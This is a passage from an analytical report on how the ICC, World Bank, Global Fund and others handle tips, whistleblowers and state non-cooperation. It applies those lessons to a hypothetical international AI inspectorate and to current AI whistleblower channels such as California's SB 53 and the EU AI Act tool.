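A Canadian judge who authorises a wiretap needs reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed or will commit a crime. Tips can supply those grounds. Courts consider how specific a tip is, how credible its source is and whether the police have independently confirmed it. Nordheimer found that these tipsters had mostly repeated what others had told them. The applications contained no direct factual evidence to support the rumours, and the police had not done enough to find any.

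The judge excluded the recordings. The prosecutors decided they had no reasonable prospect of a conviction without them and presented no evidence. That February the judge acquitted the three remaining defendants, Kevin Wallace, Ramesh Shah and Zulfiquar Bhuiyan.

This is consistent with the Supreme Court's earlier statement that it was not unreasonable for the officer to rely on INT's information, because an officer can reasonably trust a source even when its information is not enough to justify a wiretap.

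The acquittals do not show that the tips were false, because the trial never tested them. But no court has found that the defendants planned to bribe anyone, and they are entitled to the presumption of innocence. The bank's settlement with the company does not change this, since a company may settle for commercial reasons and the bank needs much less evidence than a criminal court.

The number of tipsters may have made the case look stronger than it was, if they had all heard the same rumour. The bookkeeper's report about the gravel would have been much more useful to the police because it gave an officer something to check before going to a judge.

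INT could have asked each tipster how they knew, and perhaps it did. Its files remain closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had better evidence than the police put in their applications. The police should also have checked more themselves. An investigator who passes on a tip can prevent this mistake by marking which statements come from eyewitnesses and which are hearsay.

### The records Kenya did not hand over

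The ICC has a stronger legal claim on governments than INT does, because its member states promised in the Rome Statute to cooperate. The Kenyatta case tested whether a government would keep that promise when the suspect was its own president.

In April 2014 prosecutors asked Kenya for records of Uhuru Kenyatta's companies, land, taxes, vehicles, bank accounts and phone calls. They hoped to find out whether he had paid for the violence after the 2007 election. The prosecution had been losing witnesses, and documents might have replaced some of their testimony. Kenya provided a little of the material. Its government objected that parts of the request were too broad and that Kenyan law limited what it could disclose.

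In December 2014 the trial judges found that Kenya had fallen short of the good-faith cooperation it owed the Court, but they also blamed prosecutors for not pressing harder and earlier. They declined to report Kenya to the Assembly of States Parties, the body of member states. Two days later the Prosecutor withdrew the charges.

The prosecutor appealed against the decision not to report Kenya, and in August 2015 the appeals judges told the trial judges to reconsider it. In September 2016 the trial judges found that Kenya had failed to comply with its obligations and that this had compromised the investigation, and they referred the matter to the Assembly.

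By then the case had been over for 21 months. The Assembly can criticise a member state and put diplomatic pressure on it, but it cannot fine the state or seize the records, and Kenya faced no significant consequences.

The records might have shown payments to the attackers or nothing unusual, so it is impossible to say whether they would have saved the case. A criminal court cannot treat a government's refusal as evidence of the defendant's guilt, even when the defendant leads that government, so the uncertainty worked in Kenyatta's favour. An agreement on AI could treat a state's refusal to hand over records as a violation in itself, because the inspectorate would be judging the state as well as any individual.

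The ICC's judges have since made findings against other member states that ignored arrest warrants. Mongolia hosted Vladimir Putin in 2024 and Hungary hosted Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025, and neither country arrested its visitor. The judges referred both countries to the same Assembly.

### US sanctions on the whole Court

Those states merely failed to help the ICC. The United States, which is not a member, is trying to stop others from helping it.

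In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned Fatou Bensouda, then the Court's Prosecutor, and one of her senior colleagues. The US lifted those sanctions in 2021. President Trump signed the current sanctions order in February 2025 and used it first against Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan. In August 2026 the government added the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026). On 9 October it put the Court itself on the list. It had by then sanctioned 17 "persons" under the same order, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a compliance blog. (In sanctions law, the word can include organisations.)

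The October decision freezes any property of the Court that is in the United States or held by Americans. It also bars American people, companies and banks from dealing with the Court unless the US Treasury permits it. A temporary licence lets them maintain or wind down their dealings until 7 April 2027 (Jimenez Martinez, 2026, *Regret Is Not a Defence*), so the decision will not have its full effect until then.

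Sanctioned judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court face travel bans and frozen assets, according to AFP's *US rights groups sue Trump over ICC sanctions* (2026). MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three judges are suing the US government to have the sanctions removed. Once the licence expires, American employees who are not sanctioned may have to choose between leaving their jobs and breaking US law.

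**Suppliers.** The Treasury issued separate licences for telecommunications and business software, for pension payments and for some transactions concerning detainees. The software licence is very important because the Court kept essentially all its evidence in the cloud, according to its staff in 2025. The Court now depends on permission from a government that wants to dismantle it. Many leading AI developers and cloud companies are American, so an AI inspectorate that used their services could be in the same position.

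According to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Publishes Regulations to Implement the Executive Order Imposing Sanctions*, companies outside the United States can also be liable for causing an American to break the sanctions, and the US can sanction them for giving "material support" to someone on its list. A Dutch bank that pays the Court's staff could therefore lose access to dollars.

The campaign group Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN, 2026) wants the EU to use its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. This would give the bank a legal reason to keep the Court as a customer, but it would not restore the bank's access to dollars if the United States carried out the threat.

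US sanctions are already affecting people who bring evidence to the International Criminal Court. *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) reports that at least 20 human rights organisations have ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the Court. The figure comes from a survey of 100 non-profits by the Dutch investigative outlet Investico and the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The survey may not represent all the groups that work with the Court, but losing even these 20 would hurt the Court because such groups often know witnesses whom its staff cannot safely approach.

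Other groups fear what happened to three Palestinian groups that had asked the International Criminal Court to investigate Israel over Gaza. The US sanctioned Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights on 4 September 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Uses ICC Sanctions Against Three Leading Palestinian Rights Groups* (2025). Two months later, in Al-Haq's *The Trump Administration’s Sanctions Targeting Palestinian Human Rights Organisations* (2025), the three groups reported that all their bank accounts had been closed and that colleagues with US citizenship had been forced to resign. Al-Haq's director told Middle East Eye that the group's 45 employees had no salaries.

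Al-Haq also lost its YouTube account and the videos on it, according to the Justice Info article *Life under sanctions*. Another Palestinian group, Addameer, which the US had sanctioned separately, lost access to legal files it kept with Microsoft. Its backup was months out of date, though it eventually recovered the missing evidence. Any group that collects testimony for an investigator should keep its own recent copy where a foreign government cannot cut off access to it.

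The three groups said at the time that they would keep working with the Court despite the sanctions. Raji Sourani, who runs the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, described their response as "business as usual", according to Al-Monitor (2025). Other groups with less determination or more American donors may well stop if sanctioned.

DAWN argues that the US now claims the power to imprison individual Americans for up to 20 years for submitting evidence to the Court or representing a victim. DAWN is suing the government, so it has a reason to stress the harshest reading, and the courts may reject that reading. But witnesses have to decide whether to upload a video before the courts reach a final judgment.

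The sanctions could also weaken confidentiality. Americans who hold property belonging to the Court must report it to the Treasury. If an American bank froze a payment for a protected witness's rent, its report might help reveal where the witness lived. None of these accounts describes such a leak, but the Court has good reason to keep witness payments out of the American banking system.

### What Washington wants from the member states

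The US wants the ICC to have power only over nationals of its member states, according to van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. The ICC can also try foreigners for crimes committed on a member's territory. The US never agreed to this and objects on that ground. But countries routinely try foreigners for crimes committed on their soil without asking the foreigners' governments, and ICC members have in effect shared that power with the ICC. If they accepted the American demand, a non-member could send soldiers into a member state without any risk that the ICC would try them.

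In September 2026, President Trump called on all members of the ICC treaty to leave it, according to *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (Anderson, 2026). Some had recently left, but 125 remained.

The Court's members opened their annual meeting on 30 November. Jimenez Martinez (2026) recounts in *Governing Under Siege* that they had moved it from New York to The Hague and cut it from 11 days to eight because some of the Court's officials were under sanctions and many campaigners could not enter the United States. Diplomats expected to choose who would lead any talks with Washington, but not to agree on reforms. Some said privately that the members could clarify whether the Court may prosecute sitting leaders of countries that have not joined. The State Department has presented the months before 7 April as time for the members to address its concerns.

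## When a report damages the investigating organisation

Governments can also pressure an organisation by withholding money after its own investigators report something embarrassing. Several donors did this to the Global Fund in 2011, after its Inspector General found fraud in its grants. The ICC faced a similar problem involving an individual in 2024, when staff reported an allegation against the Prosecutor.

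### What the Global Fund found and published

In December 2010 the office of John Parsons, the Fund's Inspector General, gave the Board a progress report. More than a third of the Mali health ministry's funding for tuberculosis and malaria had gone missing, according to Garmaise (2011). The investigators had found fraudulent invoices in Mali and a similar pattern in Mauritania, and criminal investigations had begun in both countries.

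On 7 December the Global Fund (2010) itself announced that it had suspended grants in Mali, and it estimated the loss there at about $4 million.

The final report on Mali described a long failure of supervision. For six years the fraud got past five "checkpoints", according to Aidspan, a group that monitors the Fund. These included outside auditors, the local agents the Fund paid to watch its grants, and the Fund's own secretariat. The accountant hired to oversee the grants had a history of financial crime.

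It is unclear how much the investigators relied on tips. Press reports credited the Inspector General's office and its audits. An auditor can catch a forged invoice without an informant by asking the supplier whether it issued the invoice. But some people in the ministry presumably knew about the fraud during those six years, and a tip from one of them might have ended it much earlier.

### The January story and the donors

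The Associated Press reported the findings on 23 January 2011, in a story that Global Policy Forum republished. According to the story, 67% of the money spent on an AIDS programme in Mauritania, 36% of the money spent on a programme in Mali and 30% of grants to Djibouti had been misspent. In Zambia, $3.5 million of spending had no supporting documents, and one accountant had taken $104,130.

The Fund replied the next day that the story contained "no new revelations", according to PBS's *Global Fund responds to corruption reports*. It said it had found grave misuse in only four of the 145 countries that received its grants. It was demanding the return of $34 million of the $13 billion it had paid out, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Global Fund faces problems of fraud among recipients* (2011).

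Germany suspended all its payments, including $270 million it had pledged for 2011, and Sweden suspended its annual $85 million, according to International Business Times' *Global health fund rocked by scandal; Germany suspends payments*. The European Commission also withheld money for a time, according to Associated Press' *Multibillion-dollar health fund fires watchdog* (2012).

The British government, by contrast, gave the Fund high marks for transparency in a review of international aid bodies that March, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Global Fund* (2011).

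### What the sums measure

The Fund and the press both quoted real figures, but the figures measured different things. The table also includes the losses the Inspector General reported later that year, taken from Aidspan's *OIG Releases 12 New Audit and Investigation Reports*.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $34 million | Money the Fund was trying to recover in January 2011 |
| $44.2 million | Losses the Inspector General had identified before 31 October 2011, in the four countries and several others |
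| $18.8 million | Further losses in the reports published on 31 October 2011 |
| $13 billion | Everything the Fund had paid out by January 2011, most of it never examined by the Inspector General |
| $355 million | Germany's pledge for 2011 plus Sweden's annual contribution, both suspended |

The Fund's $34 million is about 0.3% of the $13 billion. Nobody had looked for fraud in most of the $13 billion, so this percentage is not a fraud rate.

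The percentages in the press were misleading in the other direction. If $4 million was 36% of the spending examined in Mali, investigators had examined only about $11 million there. The Global Fund (2012) later put the loss on Mauritania's HIV grant at $4.23 million, and if that was 67% of the spending, the total was about $6 million. The two most alarming percentages therefore applied to roughly $17 million in total. The Inspector General had probably also looked first where he expected trouble.

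A better estimate came 18 months after the headlines. An audit published in July 2012 covered a sample of grants worth $3.8 billion in 27 countries and found that outright fraud accounted for 0.5% of that money, or about $19 million. That figure excludes spending that was merely undocumented, like most of the money in Zambia.

The two donors suspended $355 million, about ten times what the Fund was trying to recover. They delayed this money rather than cancelling it, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as a cost of the scandal. A delay can still harm patients, because clinics can't postpone giving them HIV drugs until donors resume payment.

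### Was the Fund punished for being open?

The Global Fund was to some extent penalised for investigating its own grants and publishing what it found. It had announced the Mali suspensions almost seven weeks before the Associated Press story, but donors withheld money only after the story appeared. They seem to have been responding more to the publicity than to the fraud. A funder that never examined its grants would have had nothing to publish and would have kept its money.

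The donors had a reasonable case, because five layers of supervision had failed in Mali, including the Fund's own. Germany was also treating the Fund much as the Fund had treated Mali. Michel Kazatchkine, then the Fund's executive director, had called suspensions "a structured way to work with a country" to fix problems. But Germany stopped its whole contribution over losses that the Fund had found itself and was already trying to recover, which gives other organisations a reason to look less carefully.

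The Fund appointed an independent panel to review its financial controls. The panel advised the Inspector General to concentrate on newer grants, from the sixth funding round onwards. This made sense because some of the grants his office had just audited were already over, so they had no future spending to protect. Following this advice would also have spared the Fund some embarrassing discoveries about its early years.

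At the end of 2011 the Fund cancelled a planned round of grants. It expected to make no new ones until 2014, according to PMLive, a pharmaceutical news site. PMLive blamed the donors who had withheld money and said the shortfall led Kazatchkine to resign in January 2012. PMLive's explanation is probably too simple. An article in Nature, quoted in Health Care Renewal's *Why Did the Global Fund Fire its Inspector General?* (2012), also blamed the global financial crisis. The Fund had said it needed at least $13 billion for 2011 to 2013 (not the $13 billion in the table), and a year's contributions from Germany and Sweden came to less than 3% of that.

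### The Inspector General's dismissal

The Board dismissed Parsons on 15 November 2012 and called his performance "unsatisfactory". Reuters, as quoted by the health policy organisation KFF, reported that the Board relied on its own review, an outside peer review of the audit function and a report by its audit and ethics committee. The Board added that it fully supported a strong and independent Inspector General's office.

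Parsons disputed this. *John Parsons Appeals Dismissal* (Garmaise, 2013) reports that his lawyer appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment cases against many international bodies, and filed a defamation claim over the Board's press release. It is unclear how either case ended.

Supporters of the Global Fund's dismissed inspector general said he had lost his job for finding too much fraud. In *AHF Blasts Global Fund for "Hatchet Job" In Firing Inspector General* (2012), the AIDS Healthcare Foundation accused the Board of not welcoming scrutiny. According to the Government Accountability Project, a member of the audit and ethics committee said that its chair had pressed members to support the dismissal, and that he himself was forced out after he refused.

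The Board may have been right to dismiss Parsons. An inspector general can uncover real fraud and still run a poor audit department, and the Board had an outside review. But its members discussed the matter in a confidential session, according to a later Global Fund document, and the Board includes donors and recipient governments whom his reports had embarrassed. Outsiders so have no good way to tell whether the dismissal was fair or vindictive. The Fund could have made this easier by requiring someone outside the Board to approve the removal of an inspector general.

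### Who controls publication now

The Global Fund still publishes its Inspector General's reports, under rules that the Board last amended in November 2025. According to the Fund's *Disclosure of Reports issued by the Office of the Inspector General*, published investigation reports omit the names of people and organisations. Board members receive the names in confidence, and the Inspector General's office can share them with others who need them to manage risks.

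The Board's audit committee sees each report first and has a week to comment. The Inspector General must consider its comments but doesn't have to accept them. Management has more influence over when a report is published. An investigation report goes online a week after the Fund's secretariat confirms its final decisions on matters such as contract claims and sanctions against suppliers. The policy sets no deadline for those decisions, so managers who dislike a report could delay its publication by taking longer to make them.

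The Inspector General can also propose withholding all or part of a report. The leaders of the Board and the committee then decide how to approve the request. One permitted reason is that publication might expose a whistleblower to retaliation. Another is that it might "needlessly expose the Global Fund to the risk of legal action", which could cover a lot of embarrassing material. The full Board hears about every restriction, but in a closed session, so the public may never learn that a report exists.

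### The first report about Karim Khan

The person accused at the ICC ran the office that investigates war crimes, whereas most of the people accused at the Global Fund worked for grant recipients.

The Court's Independent Oversight Mechanism (IOM) investigates misconduct by staff and elected officials, and answers to the Assembly of States Parties rather than the Prosecutor. On 3 May 2024 a third party told the IOM about alleged harassment by an elected official, according to the Assembly's *Annual report of the Head of the Independent Oversight Mechanism* (2024). The Assembly's president, Päivi Kaukoranta, later confirmed that the official was Karim Khan.

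Khan was accused of sexual misconduct towards a woman who worked for him, and two colleagues she had confided in made the report, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP investigation into misconduct allegations against prosecutor who charged Netanyahu*. He has always denied the allegation.

The Court's harassment rules required the IOM to ask the woman for her views before deciding whether to investigate. She did not want to make a formal complaint, even when the IOM suggested handing the matter to an outside body, and she would neither confirm nor deny what her colleagues had said. The IOM closed its inquiry after five days without questioning Khan. ABC News reported in *UN watchdog to conduct probe into sexual misconduct allegations* that she had not trusted the IOM, and the Associated Press later reported that she had feared retaliation.

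Kaukoranta defended the IOM in the Assembly of States Parties' *President of the ASP statement on alleged misconduct*, saying that it seeks an alleged victim's consent before it investigates. But the rule the IOM quoted only requires it to hear the person's views, and leaves the decision to the IOM.

There are good reasons to let an alleged victim refuse an investigation, since it could expose her to gossip and questioning about something she wanted to keep private. But when the accused controls her career, a refusal may only show that she is afraid. The IOM could perhaps have taken statements from the two colleagues and quietly preserved messages and travel records in case she changed her mind. This would also have been risky, since anyone in the Prosecutor's office who handled the request might have guessed what it was about.

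The IOM had recently done better with an anonymous complaint in another case. In December 2022 it received an unsigned letter accusing an unnamed elected official of bullying staff. It interviewed more than 50 witnesses and found some of the allegations true. So many people had worked with the official that the case did not depend on any one of them.

During that investigation, a second elected official refused to answer questions and then approached one of the people affected, who felt intimidated and considered withdrawing. The IOM wanted to keep the official away from other witnesses but was told the rules did not allow it. The official eventually received a written reprimand.

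### The move to an outside investigator

The allegations against Khan became public in October 2024. Khan then asked the IOM to investigate them, along with what he called apparent disinformation, according to Journalists for Justice. Middle East Eye reports that the IOM closed this second inquiry too after the woman again declined to cooperate.

On 11 November Kaukoranta announced an outside investigation. In a statement by the Assembly of States Parties, she said that the IOM was competent to do the work but had no objection to the move, partly because of "perceptions of possible and future conflicts of interest". One such conflict was easy to foresee because the IOM's next head, who started that December, had worked for the Prosecutor's office. He has since introduced a procedure for staff to withdraw from cases and a list of outside investigators who can replace them, according to the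 Assembly of States Parties' *Annual report of the Head of the Independent Oversight Mechanism* (2025).

The investigation went to OIOS. The Court's rules allowed only the IOM to investigate elected officials, according to Opinio Juris' *The Independent Oversight Mechanism* (2025), so it was doubtful whether the Assembly could assign the investigation to another body.

Even the outside investigator may have had a conflict of interest. According to a Guardian report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Some at ICC said to question integrity of UN inquiry*, the director of investigations at OIOS had worked closely with Khan for years on a UN inquiry into Islamic State. Khan's lawyers denied any relationship and said the two had not communicated for some years. Few people investigate international officials for a living, and many of them have worked for one another.

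In April 2025, OIOS was also examining whether Khan had retaliated against staff who reported the allegations or criticised how he handled them, according to Reuters' *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan accused of retaliation for sexual misconduct allegation*. Five unnamed sources said he had demoted at least four people. His lawyers rejected the claims. Khan went on leave in May, and his two deputies took over the office.

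### Two reports and a vote

Five bodies eventually considered the allegations.

| Body | What it decided |
|---|---|
| IOM | Closed its inquiries after the woman declined to take part |
| OIOS | Found a "factual basis" for the allegations, according to Reuters' sources |
| Panel of three judges | Reported in March 2026 that the evidence did not prove the allegations beyond reasonable doubt |
| Bureau of the Assembly (21 states) | Suspended Khan on 8 June 2026 and referred the case to all the member states |
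| Assembly of States Parties | Found serious misconduct and removed him on 24 July 2026, with 82 states in favour |

OIOS gave the judges about 150 pages of findings and more than 5,000 pages of evidence, according to Middle East Eye. Their conclusion, which DW reported, does not contradict the UN's, because the judges applied the standard for a criminal conviction. But the case was about whether Khan should keep his job, and even the UN's "clear and convincing" test for dismissing staff is less strict. The Assembly should have settled which standard applied before anyone saw the evidence.

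The Bureau also changed its own rules and the Court's while the case was under way, according to *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev, 2026). The paper points out that the Bureau owed the member states a reasoned explanation for rejecting the advice of judges it had chosen. The Bureau kept its June decision confidential, so the public could not see how it had answered the judges.

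After the vote, Kaukoranta said the states had considered the UN's evidence, the judges' report and submissions from both Khan and the woman, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*. She described the case as an internal workplace complaint. *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (Quell, Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that, according to documents seen by the Associated Press, Khan had a sexual relationship with the woman and tried to stop her from pursuing her allegations. Khan disputes those findings.

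His lawyers argue that the vote was political and did not establish his guilt, according to Justice Info. He plans to challenge it, and the only obvious place to do so is the tribunal that Parsons used. It is unclear whether that tribunal can overrule a vote by member states to remove someone they elected.

The Court's opponents also used the report against it. Khan had asked for an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu in May 2024, the same month his staff went to the IOM. After the vote, Israel's ambassador to the UN said that Khan had used the warrant to distract from the allegations. Just Security cites a Guardian report that an intelligence operation with foreign links had targeted the woman. The warrant remains in force, since only the Court's judges can withdraw it. But a staff member who believes in the Court's work may hesitate to report its most prominent official if hostile governments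 will benefit.

### Who should receive such a complaint

Suppose the bookkeeper discovers that her employer is paying an investigator at INT to ignore its invoices. If she uses the World Bank's ordinary form, her complaint goes to INT. She needs another channel for her complaint and has to know about that channel before she writes.

The first requirement is that nobody should receive a complaint about themselves or about anyone they work for. An organisation can arrange this with a written rule, as the IOM did for complaints about its own investigators. In January 2023 a witness accused them of conducting a humiliating interview. The head of the IOM consulted the Assembly's president, as the rule required, and sent the complaint to the investigation service of a UN organisation. The reviewers studied the transcript and the audio recording and cleared the investigators nine months later. Because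 the IOM had recorded the interview, the reviewers did not have to choose between two people's memories.

The Khan complaint shows that a separate recipient is not enough. The IOM did not work for Khan, but the woman did not trust it, and the Assembly had not decided who should take over. The Assembly had to choose an investigator, a standard of proof and a voting procedure during Khan's case, so both his supporters and his critics could suspect that someone had chosen the rules to get a particular result. The process took almost 27 months from the first report to the vote.

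It is harder to find a recipient who loses nothing if the complaint is true. The Global Fund's Board did not steal any money, but it had to raise money from the governments that read Parsons's reports. Moving complaints to another office would not have removed this conflict of interest, because the Fund would still have suffered when the findings came out. Donors could reduce the conflict by promising not to suspend payments over losses that an organisation finds, publishes and tries to recover, unless it fails to fix its controls. An AI inspectorate would need a similar promise from its members, since its most important finding might be that its own inspectors had missed something.

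The ICC plans to elect Khan's successor in December 2027, and in February of that year the IOM will open a new confidential channel for allegations against the applicants, according to the ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*. People should find it easier to report an applicant than a sitting Prosecutor, who might be their boss for nine years. But the IOM may struggle to keep up. It received 76 reports in the year to September 2025, up from 43, and its three investigators had an average of 32 matters each, at least twice the recommended number.

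## Conditions an international AI inspectorate would face

No international AI inspectorate exists, and governments do not appear to be negotiating one. The closest thing to a new institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which 29 countries signed a treaty to establish in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). It is unclear whether the organization will have power to inspect developers.

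The UN now has a forum on AI governance that is open to all countries. But governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes another obstacle, the growing divide between the US and China. An inspectorate that could not enter American and Chinese data centres would miss most of the leading developers.

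### Whistleblowers in the proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, describes in some detail how an inspectorate could operate. Owners would have to declare any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for training AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. The treaty's technical body would run protected reporting channels, and people who reported hidden chips would receive protection and incentives.

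Confidential reports would matter most for finding small clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For a cluster of 50 chips in a warehouse, the technician who wired it up might be the inspectorate's only realistic source.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three of the others are technical, such as security features in chips, and the remaining two are interviews and national intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their reliability is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

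Baker and colleagues also do more to address state surveillance than the older bodies do with their web forms. Encryption does not protect an engineer whose government has compromised her computer or put a camera above her desk. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectorate controls. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had something to report. Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest suppliers, some of which have around 100,000 employees.

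*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists whistleblowers among 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The older bodies' guidelines forbid investigators from paying witnesses. Rewards can tempt people to lie, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation.

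*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and possible to set up in under a year. That is plausible for opening a website and an office, but it seems optimistic for arranging asylum for whistleblowers, because an inspectorate has no territory and the ICC has struggled to find enough countries to take its witnesses.

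### Channels that AI workers can use now

The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, has a reporting tool much like OLAF's mailbox. People with a professional connection to a provider the office supervises can use any EU language to report suspected breaches of the act, and can attach documents. They can stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool opened in late November 2025 and is meant for contractors, shareholders and managers as well as employees, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

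Other people can complain through a separate form, but they must identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. A neighbour who sees something odd at a data centre is therefore less protected than a shareholder.

When the European Commission opened its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, it warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach had no legal protection from retaliation. It said the EU's whistleblower directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The directive probably won't help an engineer whose contract is governed by Californian law.

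California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

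Suppose an engineer at an AI developer runs a safety test and finds that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and her manager deletes the result. She is probably a covered employee, because testing for such dangers is her job. If the company punished her for reporting this and she sued, she would have to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons.

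SB 53 would probably not protect the engineer at all if she were a contractor doing the same test, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The institute points out that developers often use contractors for this work. It also criticises the $10,000 maximum state fine for retaliation, given that a large developer must by definition have revenue above $500 million. The engineer can also sue for damages, which may worry the company more than the fine.

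All employees, not only covered employees, are protected if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so an engineer could report that the company's published safety summary was false without having to estimate how many people the model might kill.

| Channel | Who can use it | Can they stay anonymous? | Can officials ask them questions? | Figures on use |
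|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | People with a professional connection to AI providers it supervises | Yes | Yes, through a secure inbox | None apparent |
| Internal channel at a large developer in California | Covered employees | Yes | The law requires monthly updates but no way to ask questions | Officers and directors see the reports every quarter |
| California's Attorney General | Employees | SB 53 makes no such promise | SB 53 describes no system | Annual reports begin in 2027 |
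| New York's Attorney General | Workers and others with inside knowledge | Yes | No system described | None apparent |

SB 53 deals with one conflict of interest that caused trouble at the ICC. If a report accuses an officer or director, the developer does not have to show it to that person in the quarterly briefing. But the developer still runs the channel, and a developer that has hidden a test result from the public may not investigate itself thoroughly.

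In September 2026, New York's Attorney General invited AI workers to use an existing portal, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The state's law on large AI developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

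No public evidence yet shows how well any of these channels work. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish annual anonymised totals of covered employees' reports. Those totals would be a better basis for planning an inspectorate than anything from the World Bank, though they will cover only one state and perhaps very few reports.

### Five differences from the older bodies

**Few people may know about a violation.** Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knew about a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be about 94% if 287 people knew, and about 10% if only ten did. The 1% is invented, and colleagues' decisions are not really independent. A developer hiding a violation would also choose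 the ten carefully, which would lower the chance further.

AI is also taking over more of the work of AI development, so future projects may have fewer people who could report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest training the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but whoever removed it could report the change.

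The older record is therefore a poor guide to how many reports to expect, but it is more useful for learning how to protect the people who make them. If only four people saw the engineer's test result, removing her name from a document would help her as little as it helped the bookkeeper.

**The evidence may be secret.** The code for a leading AI model is valuable to competitors and possibly to foreign armies. The invoices that OLAF and INT examine are rarely state secrets, so most of what they have learned about handling evidence is less informative here. The Lubanga case is more relevant, because ICC judges halted it over documents that the UN would not let them read.

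Baker and colleagues propose a way for an inspectorate to check a developer's declarations without seeing its code. The developer would put the declarations on a computer in a supervised room, where an employee would read the ones about her own work and tell the inspectorate whether they were true. Neither side's supervisor could see her screen. This could reveal a false declaration, but the inspectorate would still need other evidence to prove it was false.

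Military work is harder to cover. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. An international agreement with similar exceptions would leave out some of the projects that other countries most want to check.

**The state under inspection may be the one that broke the rules.** The older record is most informative here. If a government ran a secret project, or protected a company that did, an AI inspectorate would face the problem the ICC had with Kenya's records.

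Scher notes that no country has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the state being inspected cannot refuse. A government might hesitate to accuse a trading partner, or fear an inspection in return. An AI inspectorate that could order inspections itself, based on an employee's report, would depend less on governments' willingness to request them.

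**The proof may lie in computer records.** A bribe usually leaves traces in at least two sets of accounts, but a developer may control every log of a training run and could delete or rewrite them. The older bodies' methods for tracing payments are therefore less useful, though it still makes sense to prefer, as they do, records that the suspect does not control. An electricity meter could serve the same purpose as the quarry's log by showing that chips were working hard in a month when the developer had declared them idle.

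Meters will miss some violations. A study that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100s could supply, and no meter would detect work on that scale. But research is difficult, and researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so investigators may find notes even where meters detected nothing.

Computer evidence also has a big advantage over evidence of bribery because investigators can try to reproduce it. An inspectorate that obtained the engineer's model could run the safety test again, and a matching result would support her report without her having to testify. The inspectorate would need staff who could run such tests. California's Attorney General has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

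**Harm may come sooner.** The older bodies mostly investigate money already lost or crimes already committed. Delay harms their work, but a debt from 2019 is still worth collecting in 2026. A report about a model due for release next week loses most of its value after the release. The older bodies' timetables are therefore less useful as a guide for an AI inspectorate, though they show the kind of delays it would need to avoid.

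### What 500 reports a year might require

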